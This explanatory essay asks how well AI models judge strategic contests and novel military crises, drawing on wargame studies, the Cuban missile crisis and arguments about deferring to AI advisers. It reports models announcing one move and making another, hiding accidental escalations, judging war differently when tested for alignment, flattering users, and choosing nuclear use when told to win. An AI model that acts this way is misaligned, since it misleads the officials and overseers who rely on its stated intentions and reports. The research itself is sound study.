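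Self-play works because each copy of a program learns to exploit the other's habits. If one copy never bluffs, the other learns to fold to its bets, and bluffing becomes profitable again. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable methods move closer to a strategy that cannot be beaten on average. Pluribus learned by acting and being penalised for its errors, much as Dependence requires, but it made millions of errors without loss to anyone. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) takes the idea further with a specialised poker program that reads the record of earlier hands. In training, the program learned to exploit several types of weak opponent while remaining competitive against equilibrium play.

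Language models can learn this way too. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a small open model by having it play both sides of simple games and reinforcing the moves that won. After practising only a three-card version of poker, it improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning, more than it did after imitating 25,000 games by an expert player. So the loop of attempt, score and update that Barber and Denain describe also works when an opponent replaces the unit test, and some of what the model learns carries over to other tasks.

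But a minister doesn't need poker skills for mathematics, and better mathematics scores don't show that the model would be harder to exploit in a negotiation. Self-play may also teach the wrong lessons in games where people can gain by cooperating, because two copies of a program can settle on conventions that no human shares. Meta's Cicero, which reached human level in the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, avoided this by also learning from records of human games and by keeping its plans close to what people tend to do.

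The US military has started to use such opponents in training. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that Marines and other personnel will fight simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups against an AI that adjusts its plans during the game. The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

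Even a decisive win for the machine would be little evidence about text-trained models, because the machine uses computational game theory. It comes from Strategy Robot, a company that Sandholm founded. The language model in the tournament will instead discuss the players' finished games with them and suggest how they could improve. This is much like the teacher's role in TextCraft, except that the students are people.

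### How Maloo's predictions have fared

Maloo's division between chess-like and poker-like work has been a poor guide to which tasks are hard for models, even in chess and poker. In Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and eighth out of ten at poker. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the worst at chess but made a profit at poker. Several of the weaker models had trouble even making legal chess moves late in the game, although every piece was visible.

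He was right that models have patterns an opponent can find and use. Foster's experiments show this most clearly. In TextCraft, Sonnet opened with soldiers in almost every game and so lost to a much weaker model with a good handbook. He was wrong to think that models could not adapt within an encounter, as the rock-paper-scissors matches and the games between Astra and Fable show. He also doubted that greater intelligence would help. That looks wrong for the overall quality of play, given how far poker losses have fallen since GPT-4. He may still be right about predictability, since Foster's models were recent and could not vary their choices properly without a tool.

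No Substitute therefore fails as a general claim. The record in the context window, written accounts of other players' experience, and training against opponents each supply some of what reading leaves out. How much they supply varies greatly between models, and nobody has measured it against experienced people in anything as complicated as TextCraft.

Maloo also doubted that a model would recognize a politely worded exchange as a contest, and this prediction remains almost untested. The poker prompts named the game, TextCraft's instructions were to destroy the enemy's command centre, and even Foster's neutral wording included what each side stood to gain. A supplier's friendly message asking whether the delivery date is flexible would not include a list of payoffs.

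## Judgment in crises without precedent

The rules of poker and TextCraft stay the same from one match to the next, so players can learn from earlier matches, including other people's. A government in a crisis may have no similar crisis to learn from. A minister then has less relevant experience and a model has fewer relevant texts, and it isn't obvious whose judgment suffers more.

### How new a crisis can be

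Every crisis is new in its details. Bank runs involve different banks and sums each time, but central bankers know how a run works and have a good idea of what stops one. A crisis is harder to handle when its structure is new, meaning who can do what to whom, what each side knows, and what is likely to follow from each move. It is harder still when it involves a kind of actor or weapon nobody has dealt with before.

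| What is new | Example | What earlier cases still teach |
|---|---|---|
| Only the facts | A run on another bank | Most of what matters |
| The structure | Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962 | How the people and the weapons behave, but not how the crisis will unfold |
| The kind of actor or weapon | An attack by AI agents that no government ordered | General principles, such as checking a warning before acting on it |

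A novel crisis is an urgent, high-stakes situation whose structure, not just its details, lacks close precedent. A bank run doesn't count, however frightening, because its structure is familiar. The category has vague boundaries, and people in the middle of a crisis may mistake a new structure for one they know.

### Odds that nobody knows

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the odds, as in roulette, or can estimate them from many similar cases, as insurers do for house fires. Under uncertainty, they have no basis for estimating the odds. A government facing a novel crisis, for example, has no set of similar crises from which to work out the chance of war.

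Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who later advised the Pentagon during the Cuban missile crisis, described a bet that separates known odds from unknown ones. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When people can bet on either red or black to win a prize, most choose red. When the options are "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow". No single estimate fits both choices, because the first implies that fewer than 30 balls are black and the second implies that more than 30 are. People seem to be avoiding the odds they don't know.

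Some decision theorists reply that a rational person can attach a probability to anything, and superforecasters do this well for elections and border clashes. But people trust superforecasters' numbers because those forecasters have been scored on hundreds of questions. Kennedy put the chance of war in October 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. Nobody can check that estimate against a record, and nobody could check a model's estimate that way either.

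Not knowing the odds matters most when one outcome is far worse than the rest. Suppose that tolerating the missiles in Cuba would have done the United States 10 units of harm, a successful invasion 5, and an invasion that met nuclear weapons 1,000. If the chance of meeting them is p, the expected harm from invading is 5 + 995p, which is lower than the harm from tolerating the missiles only if p is below about 0.5%. An adviser who puts the chance at 0.1% should recommend invasion, and one who puts it at 5% should oppose it, though both would call the danger small. No one in 1962 had experience that could show which of them was right.

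The calculation also assumes that the advisers have thought of every important possibility. An adviser can't put a probability on a danger that no one has thought of.

### What Kennedy's advisers knew

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He assembled a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, whose recorded meetings run to 43 hours and 260,000 words by Payne's count. Several advisers had a great deal of experience, but not of a confrontation like this one.

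| Adviser | Relevant experience | Early position |
|---|---|---|
| Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force | Directed the firebombing of Japan | Air strike |
| Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Commanded an airborne division in Normandy | Air strike |
| Dean Acheson, former secretary of state | Ran American diplomacy when the Korean War began | Air strike |
| Robert McNamara, defense secretary | Analysed wartime bombing, then ran Ford | Raised a blockade on the first evening |
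| Llewellyn Thompson, former ambassador to Moscow | Knew Khrushchev personally | Blockade |
| Robert Kennedy, attorney general | No military command or diplomatic post | Raised invasion at first, then opposed a surprise attack |

At the first meeting, the main options were attacks of various sizes, and the president expected at least to destroy the missiles. He announced a blockade six days later. In a television interview that December, he said that he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

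The advisers didn't know that about 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate. Those troops had around 100 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, and McNamara learned of these only at a conference in Havana in 1992. The US Navy also didn't know that each of four Soviet submarines in the area carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make one of the submarines surface. By some accounts, its captain thought that war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo.

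Experience of earlier wars was a poor guide to these dangers. LeMay told Kennedy that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, but Hitler had no nuclear weapons. Experience of things that had not changed was more useful. On 27 October, Thompson argued that Khrushchev might settle for a promise not to invade Cuba, because he could then say he had saved it. Khrushchev later said this, although the settlement also included the secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

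Precedents can mislead when an opponent does something new. In September 1962, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because it was not known to have stationed any abroad. A model trained on everything published by then would have had the same precedent and might well have made the same mistake.

Models can also follow a precedent too closely. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that in their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They distinguish reciting history in this way from reasoning, and want to find out when models switch between the two.

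General reasoning carries over to new cases best, and it isn't obviously more available to people than to models. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no experience of a nuclear attack. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that he recommended against retaliating because a real attack would almost certainly have been much larger. The article credits his instinct and character, and calls it uncertain whether an AI would have done the same when doctrine called for immediate retaliation. Character may have given Petrov the courage to act on his conclusion, but his argument can be stated in one sentence, and a model could have learned it from text or worked it out.

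### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested models in simulated crises since at least 2024, though the models from that year are now outdated. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of a model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested escalated, sometimes abruptly. GPT-4-Base, which had no training after pretraining, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time and once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." The other four models, which did have such training, chose nuclear actions at most about 0.2% of the time.

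The other early study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, with similar teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American carrier group meets a large number of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. An American autonomous weapon then misfires and kills some of the militia, and the teams must plan for China's response. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9.

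The models were more aggressive than the experts in some set-ups. When a model had to simulate the team's discussion before choosing, it became more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts. The simulated teammates hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as "aggressive sociopaths", did not significantly change their choices. Arguments among Kennedy's advisers helped change the plan, so a team like this would have been of little use to him.

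Payne's simulated nuclear crises from February 2026 are longer and more demanding. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The side that chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

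Recording forecasts, announcements and actions separately made deception visible. Claude usually did what it had announced when it chose a low level of escalation. At the middle levels, where nuclear threats begin to give way to nuclear use, it exceeded what it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its recent record but didn't adjust.

Results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

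| Model | Open-ended games won | Games with a deadline won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its rivals could safely escalate past it, but when there was a deadline, it waited and then escalated sharply. On turn 19 of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Gemini's description of GPT-5.2's record was accurate, but that record came from earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 still had time to wait. Such changes in behavior make non-stationary domains difficult, and this one happened within a single game.

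These percentages come from very few games. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. One of those scenarios told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by turn 4 of that scenario. Claude, playing the same scenario against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their starting positions, because the intelligence was uncertain and acting on it might cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. This caution was close to Petrov's, and Claude won the game.

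Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting line, in about 7% of moves. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming". But the rules gave territory to the side on the higher rung, and in one scenario, the models were warned that backing down would make allies defect. The ladder also didn't include a naval blockade or a secret trade of missiles, so no model could have done what Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis.

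The models' handling of accidents is more worrying. In 18 of the 21 games, the simulation raised a nuclear-level move one to three rungs above what the model had chosen, and told only that model about the change. The instructions prompted the models to consider explaining, but none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. By contrast, when an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory in October 1962, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that it had been a navigational error and that he regretted it.

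### What the 95% counts

The most quoted figure from Payne's study is 95%, but accounts disagree about what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear threats in the headline, then quotes Payne applying it to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Payne (2026) also writes in *Shall we play a game?* that such weapons were used in almost all the games.

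In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's paper (95%), both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The paper also reports that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use", but it defines this as reaching the rung of the escalation ladder for a limited nuclear strike or any higher one. Two of the higher rungs are threats to destroy cities. A side could therefore be counted because it jumped straight to such a threat, or because an accident pushed a lesser move up the ladder. The number of games with nuclear use may be somewhat lower than 20, though it is clearly high.

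Nuclear use also looks more routine when measured by the share of games that include it than by the share of moves. Six of the 30 rungs are at or above the limited strike, so a player who chose a rung at random each turn would reach that level in about 97% of games of average length (16 turns). An appendix to the paper reports only 28 moves at or above that level that were followed by another turn, out of roughly 650 choices. Even if every final move were also that high, the total would be about one choice in nine. Only one move, by Gemini, was a deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war.

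*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulations that went differently. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage.

### Did the models learn escalation from books?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie offer an explanation based on the models' training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to stop after a limited nuclear exchange or how to live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on the enemy believing them. They express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't reach the training text. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation based on the academic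 literature but hadn't tested it.

Text contains plenty of knowledge about crises, but opponents and authors have selected it in a way that makes firmness look more common and more successful than it was. This claim is a more precise version of Non-transmission, and Robert Kennedy's memoir fits it well.

League and Dawson suspect instead that the design of the game leads models to escalate. Their models played two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border crisis, and could describe their moves in their own words. In the first version, both sides set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third, Red had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

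They ran each version only a few times, and they say this can't settle the matter. Their set-up differed from Payne's in both goals and format, so they don't know which difference explains why their first two versions stayed calm. But within their own experiment, the moves were free-form throughout, and Red's orders were the main change before the nuclear attacks began. This is some evidence that goals had an effect, though so few runs could mislead.

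A larger study helps test the missing combination, in which models choose from a list of actions but have no contest to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and asked them to recommend one of a few actions in each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

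*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game against a country that couldn't retaliate. It gave them a menu of options and told them that their leaders expected them to win, and that launching a nuclear weapon would win the game at once. Five of the nine launched in most or all runs of every version of the game, including the one in which they were already far ahead.

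| Format | Recommending, or setting own goals | With a contest to win |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | League and Dawson: ways out of the crisis | League and Dawson: nuclear use |
| Menu of options | Jensen: nuclear use in under 2% of answers | Payne: nuclear-use rungs in 95% of games; Touchent: five of nine models launched in most runs |

The columns differ much more clearly than the rows. GPT-5.2 is the best example because the same model, trained on the same text, took part in both Payne's games and Jensen's survey. If it had used nuclear weapons in 2% of turns, it would have used them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. In Payne's games it reached the nuclear-use rungs 64% of the time, and always when there was a deadline. The situation must account for much of this gap, although a long contest with a hostile opponent differs from a single question in more ways than its goal.

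Training text still seems to matter. Touchent changed only the language in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to reason, keeping the goal, the menu and the English prompt the same. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% in Japanese. In Touchent's main experiment, the model brought up moral costs and millions of lives when reasoning in Japanese, though the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims. This explanation is plausible, but no model mentioned Hiroshima, and later training may also work differently in different languages. The models that launched almost every time did so in all four languages tested.

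The two explanations are compatible. Books may supply the arguments for a nuclear threat, and an order to win may lead the model to use them. On current evidence, the order probably has more effect than the books on how far models escalate. This is not very reassuring, because real governments also tell their advisers that they want to win. A good adviser would sometimes question that order. Kennedy got the missiles out of Cuba partly by accepting a trade that he would have found humiliating if it had become public, and an adviser whose goal was a public victory would not have suggested it.

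### Why nobody can mark the answers

None of these experiments shows whether a model chose well. Lamparth and colleagues designed their game so that no action was best, and Jensen and colleagues supplied no correct answers. Payne's games have winners, but a player wins by gaining the most territory and loses no points for deaths. A designer who wanted to count deaths would have to decide how many points to subtract for the loss of a city, and the models' ranking would depend on that decision.

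A simulation also relies on an assumption about how the opponent will react, which is what a minister in a novel crisis doesn't know. When Claude threatened GPT-5.2, the result depended on how GPT-5.2 responded. A real government might have given way or struck first, and there has been no nuclear war between states that researchers could use to correct the simulation.

Even the real outcome of a crisis is weak evidence of whether the decision was good. Suppose the blockade of Cuba had a two-in-three chance of ending peacefully, and an air strike would have had an even chance. A single peaceful ending is then only slightly better evidence for the blockade than it would have been for the strike. Most people think Kennedy chose well, and they have good reasons, but these come mainly from what historians later learned about the warheads and the submarine.

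Agreement with experts can't replace a correct answer either. A model that agreed with most of Kennedy's advisers on the first day would have recommended an attack. Human players also escalate in wargames. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that escalation could be controlled. The game was useful because it made officials doubt a plan, even though it didn't show which move was right. Cohen argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026) that professional designers care more about how players reach their decisions than about who wins. She doubts that models can stand in for people, who usually play to survive.

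Researchers can still measure some things that good judgment requires. They can check a model's forecasts of its opponent's next move, as Payne did, and whether its answers stay the same when a question is repeated. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who saw only one of those answers couldn't know that another run would have contradicted it. But consistency isn't enough for good judgment, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

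Other differences are harder to interpret. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. The gap could reflect prejudice or real differences in the two countries' policies, and nobody knows how similar the right answers should be.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

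League and Dawson propose starting with one fixed version of one model and one scenario. The model would choose its moves from a menu in some runs and write its own in others. In each format, it would set its own goals in some runs and be given them in others. A few hundred runs would be enough to learn a good deal. If a model uses nuclear weapons in half of its runs, the standard error of the estimated rate is 22 percentage points with five runs and 5 points with 100.

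The experiment needs all four combinations of move format and goal because the two factors may reinforce each other. Suppose models used nuclear weapons in 5% of runs when they wrote their own moves and set their own goals, 10% when the only change was a menu of moves, 30% when the only change was an order to win, and 80% with both changes. An experimenter who tested only the first and last conditions would see the rate rise from 5% to 80% but could not tell that most of the increase came from combining the two changes.

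"Goals" should also cover more than winning. One group of models could have orders to avoid war, and another could play under rules that reward both sides if they both back down. If models still refused every concession under those rules, that would be much stronger evidence that Payne's finding reflects the models rather than his escalation ladder. The same scenario should also be played with and without a deadline.

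A test that gives a model a list of options should also let it reject them all. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had ruled out. Kennedy's advisers also began with a poor list of options, and much of their achievement was to improve it, which a test can't measure if it restricts the model to the list supplied.

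Training text is the most expensive cause to isolate, because nobody will train a leading model from scratch for one experiment. It would be cheaper to take three copies of an open model and train one further on books about deterrence, one on an equal amount of text about negotiated settlements, and one on unrelated text. All three would then play the same games. If Panda and Reddie are right, the copy trained on settlements should escalate less than the others, even when instructed to win. The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that further training can change behaviour a great deal, although GPT-4-Base also followed instructions less reliably.

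None of this would test a novel crisis unless the scenarios became less familiar. Payne based his two powers on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One leader is young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak after early setbacks, and the other is an unpredictable party veteran of humble origins. Any current model's training data includes a great deal about the real countries and their leaders. League and Dawson suggest starting from a historical case and changing it step by step, to find the point at which a model stops repeating memorized history. The Cuban missile crisis would suit this well. In one version, Khrushchev could refuse to trade his missiles in Cuba for the American ones in Turkey, and a model that had only memorized the history would still predict that he would accept.

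## How far to defer to an AI adviser

Officials won't wait for such experiments before taking advice from AI. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*). Axios also reports that the US military used Claude during its January 2026 raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials therefore have to decide how much weight to give a model's advice in a new kind of crisis, even though nobody has measured its judgment in one.

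### Four ways to use advice

Suppose a minister must decide whether the navy should stop and search a rival state's cargo ships, and a model recommends that it should. If she consults the model, she asks it for options, precedents and objections, then judges them herself. Its observation that most of the cargo is food would be just as useful to her coming from a junior clerk. If she weighs the model's advice, she treats the recommendation itself as some evidence for searching and adds it to what she already knows. If she defers, she orders the search because the model recommended it, even though its reasons haven't persuaded her. If she delegates, the model directs the navy's ships without anyone approving each order.

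The minister can consult a model safely as long as she can tell a good argument from a bad one. To weigh its advice, she needs a rough idea of how reliable it is. Deferring to it makes sense only if it is more reliable than she is on this sort of question. Delegating decisions to it also requires that somebody can catch its mistakes in time, or that the country can survive them.

Delegation can still be reasonable for narrow tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles, where a system has seconds to act and a fairly clear job. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that an official who reads a system's advice can be strongly biased by how it frames a choice, while framing may make no difference to a missile defence that runs by itself. The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the worst candidate for delegation. *Superintelligence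 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision, and suggests that doing so might attract weaker states that are losing ground. It grants that delegation could make decisions more rational, but warns that opponents can manipulate current AI systems.

People can go from consulting an AI adviser to deferring to it without deciding to. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the research institute IAPS, describes how a person may formally authorize the use of force after a system has framed the decision. If a model considers twenty options and shows a minister only three, she has deferred to it on the other seventeen.

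After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", though no written statement recorded the agreement on military decisions. Keeping a person involved rules out full delegation, but it doesn't settle how far that person should defer to the AI. A minister who approved everything a model proposed would arguably satisfy the agreement as the Treasury secretary described it.

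### Should an expert's view replace your own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once they have found a better judge. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's decision replaces some of the reasons people would otherwise act on. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, and each follows the ruling only if he agrees with it on the merits, they might as well not have asked. On Raz's account, an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than they would by deciding for themselves.

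Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from actions to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that if I have good grounds for thinking someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth about a question, that person's belief gives me a reason that replaces my own reasons and isn't just added to them.

Simple arithmetic supports deferring to an adviser that is right more often. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the adviser is right 80% of the time and the minister 55%, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 47% of questions, and the adviser is right in about 77% of those disagreements. If the minister always follows the adviser, she is right 80% of the time. If she overrides it in a quarter of their disagreements, with no skill at choosing which, her accuracy drops to about 74%. She will probably override it when her own reasons feel strongest, but that helps only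 if she is right in more than half of those cases, and the strength of her feeling is poor evidence that she is.

Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set aside her own reasons has no way to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. Her paper "Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert" (2021) concerns experts who exploit the people who trust them. A patient whose doctor abuses her and calls it treatment may have every reason to suspect him, but under Zagzebski's view she would have to set those reasons aside just when she needs them most. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, who offer evidence and explanations that the listener adds to her own.

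Zagzebski's defenders can reply that an authority's view replaces only a person's own reasons about the question itself, so evidence that the authority is incompetent or dishonest still counts. If a doctor prescribes a hundred times the usual dose, the patient can conclude that something is wrong with the doctor. This is a good reply to the extreme cases, but the two kinds of reason are often hard to separate. Suppose a model recommends attacking a neighbour that the minister believes to be harmless. Her belief is a reason not to attack and also a reason to doubt the model, so she can't set it aside when deciding whether to attack and still use it to judge the model.

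How much this matters depends on whether the minister can tell when the adviser is wrong. In a familiar field with a long record, people often can't, which is one reason simple formulas so often beat the experts in the studies Kahneman and Klein cite. Zagzebski's view suits that situation. In a novel crisis, however, the minister has little evidence that the model is the better judge, so Zagzebski's condition for deferring isn't met. Lackey's approach is safer there, though it requires more of the minister.

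### Competence and sincerity

An adviser deserves deference only if it is likely to know the answer (competence) and likely to report what it has concluded (sincerity). Most tests of models measure competence. A model is sincere, whether or not it has feelings, when its recommendation reflects its own analysis rather than what would please the user or pass a test.

In Payne's simulated crises from 2026, the models often announced one move and made another, and Payne told Axios that they were "very savvy" about it. The games show that a model's fluent statement of intent can be a poor guide to what it will do, and a minister who asks for advice sees only the statement. They don't show that a model would mislead its own side, because the models were deceiving an opponent, which human leaders also do. A minister might want an adviser that understands bluffing.

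Testing a model beforehand may not settle how far to defer to its advice. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the problem in its title. If a model's judgments about war change when it is being tested, its test answers are less useful evidence of what it would recommend in a real crisis.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, is a more ordinary threat to sincerity. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that a military system might select information that confirms what analysts already believe about an enemy. A minister makes this more likely if she starts by telling the model that she thinks the other side is bluffing. She can reduce the risk with little effort by leaving her opinion out of the question, or by having an aide put the opposite opinion to a second copy of the model and comparing the answers.

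### An adviser who is right 60% of the time

Suppose a minister faces a yes-or-no question, such as whether a blockade will make the other side negotiate. In familiar crises, a model answers such questions correctly 80% of the time. This crisis is novel, and there is an even chance that the model's skill carries over to it. If it doesn't, the model is right only 40% of the time, because it relies on patterns that now mislead. Overall, the model is right 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the minister.

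Deferring blindly raises her accuracy by five percentage points. If she could first learn whether the model's skill carried over, she would defer only when it did, and would be right 67.5% of the time. (She could reach 70% by doing the opposite of what the model recommends when it is right only 40% of the time, but people seldom know that an adviser is reliably wrong.) So in this example, knowing when to trust the model adds more to her accuracy than blind deference does.

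She can't know for certain, but she may learn something from early events. Suppose she asks the model for three forecasts that can be checked within a day or two, such as whether the other side will recall its ambassador, and defers on the main question only if at least two prove correct.

| How the minister decides | How often she is right |
|---|---|
| She relies on herself | 55% |
| She defers blindly | 60% |
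| She defers if at least two of three early forecasts were right | 64% |
| She knows whether the model's skill carries over | 67.5% |

Checking three of the model's forecasts against events provides about half the benefit of certainty, assuming that its errors on them are independent and that it is as accurate on them as on the main question. The second assumption may be false. For example, one forecast might be that an ambassador will be recalled, which could be the only conventional step in an otherwise unfamiliar crisis. When a decision is due within the hour, there is no time to see whether any forecast comes true.

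Knowing whether the minister and the model agree also helps. If their errors are independent, both are right in 33% of cases and both are wrong in 18%. Agreement therefore raises the chance that they are right to 33 out of 51, or about 65%. When they disagree, the model is right only about 55% of the time, which is little better than chance.

Agreement between the minister and the model is weaker evidence that they are right when they share sources. Suppose both have read the same intelligence report, and as a result they are both right in 40% of cases instead of 33%, while each remains as accurate as before. They now agree more often, in 65% of cases, but the answer they agree on is right only about 62% of the time. If the model only repeats the minister's stated view, their agreement is no evidence that she is right, and the probability that she is right stays at 55%.

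In simulations for RUSI, Leo Keay ran a model through hundreds of iterations of possible wars. He found that a side was most likely to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the fighting in a region, well before the state was close to collapse. He had reached a similar conclusion from exercises with human players, and he takes the agreement as corroboration. But he had given the model doctrine, historical cases and insights from wargames, so some of the agreement may come from that material.

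### Reversible and irreversible steps

A minister who is probably right may still not have enough reason to act. Suppose a step gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, compared with leaving things as they are. If p is the chance that it is right, the expected result is p × G − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(L + G).

| Loss if wrong, compared with gain if right | Chance of being right that the step requires |
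|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 67% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |

If the navy turns back a cargo ship, it can reverse the decision the next day with an apology, so the loss from being wrong might be no larger than the gain from being right. A 60% chance that the model is right is then enough to act on its advice. Sinking the ship is irreversible and could start a war. If the loss is nine times the gain, the minister needs to be 90% sure. Learning that the model's skill carried over completely would make her only 80% sure, and reaching the same answer independently would make her about 83% sure. The model's advice would still not be enough to justify sinking the ship.

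The formula doesn't always favour caution, because waiting can also do harm. Suppose that, when the drastic step is right, waiting does twice as much harm as acting would do good. Acting is then better than waiting by three times the original gain, and the required chance that the step is right falls from 90% to 75%. Advisers who wanted to bomb Cuba in 1962 argued roughly this way, since they thought the missiles would be much harder to remove once they were operational. Such an argument is weakest in its estimate of the harm from waiting, which people who favour action have a reason to exaggerate.

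A reversible step also gives the minister time to check the model's early forecasts. If she turns back one ship and the other side reacts as the model predicted, she has better reason to rely on the model when deciding about the next one. Sinking the ship may teach her just as much about the model, but too late to act on what she learns.

### Who decides what a loss is worth?

Better forecasts can improve the estimate of p, but somebody still has to choose L and G. Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, built a theory of military AI on a similar distinction. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "judgment" to mean working out the best way to act given one's goals and values, a narrower meaning than the ability to choose well when the facts are incomplete.

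*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that machine learning has made prediction cheaper, and so made good data and clear judgment more valuable. The argument comes from the economics of complements, which are goods that people use together. When coffee becomes cheaper, people drink more of it and so want more sugar. Businesses that use AI successfully often have both good data and clear judgment. In war, data may be scarce or false, and commanders may disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that rely more on AI to depend more on people, and to face a good deal of friction and controversy.

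In the cargo ship example, a government that can make forecasts with little effort can consider a hundred possible steps instead of five, but then has to decide how bad each of a hundred failures would be. The subtitle of an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), describes human judgment as both an organizational strength and a strategic liability. Judgment can be a liability because an opponent has good reason to attack whatever the other side's system depends on, for instance by feeding it false data or creating disagreement about goals.

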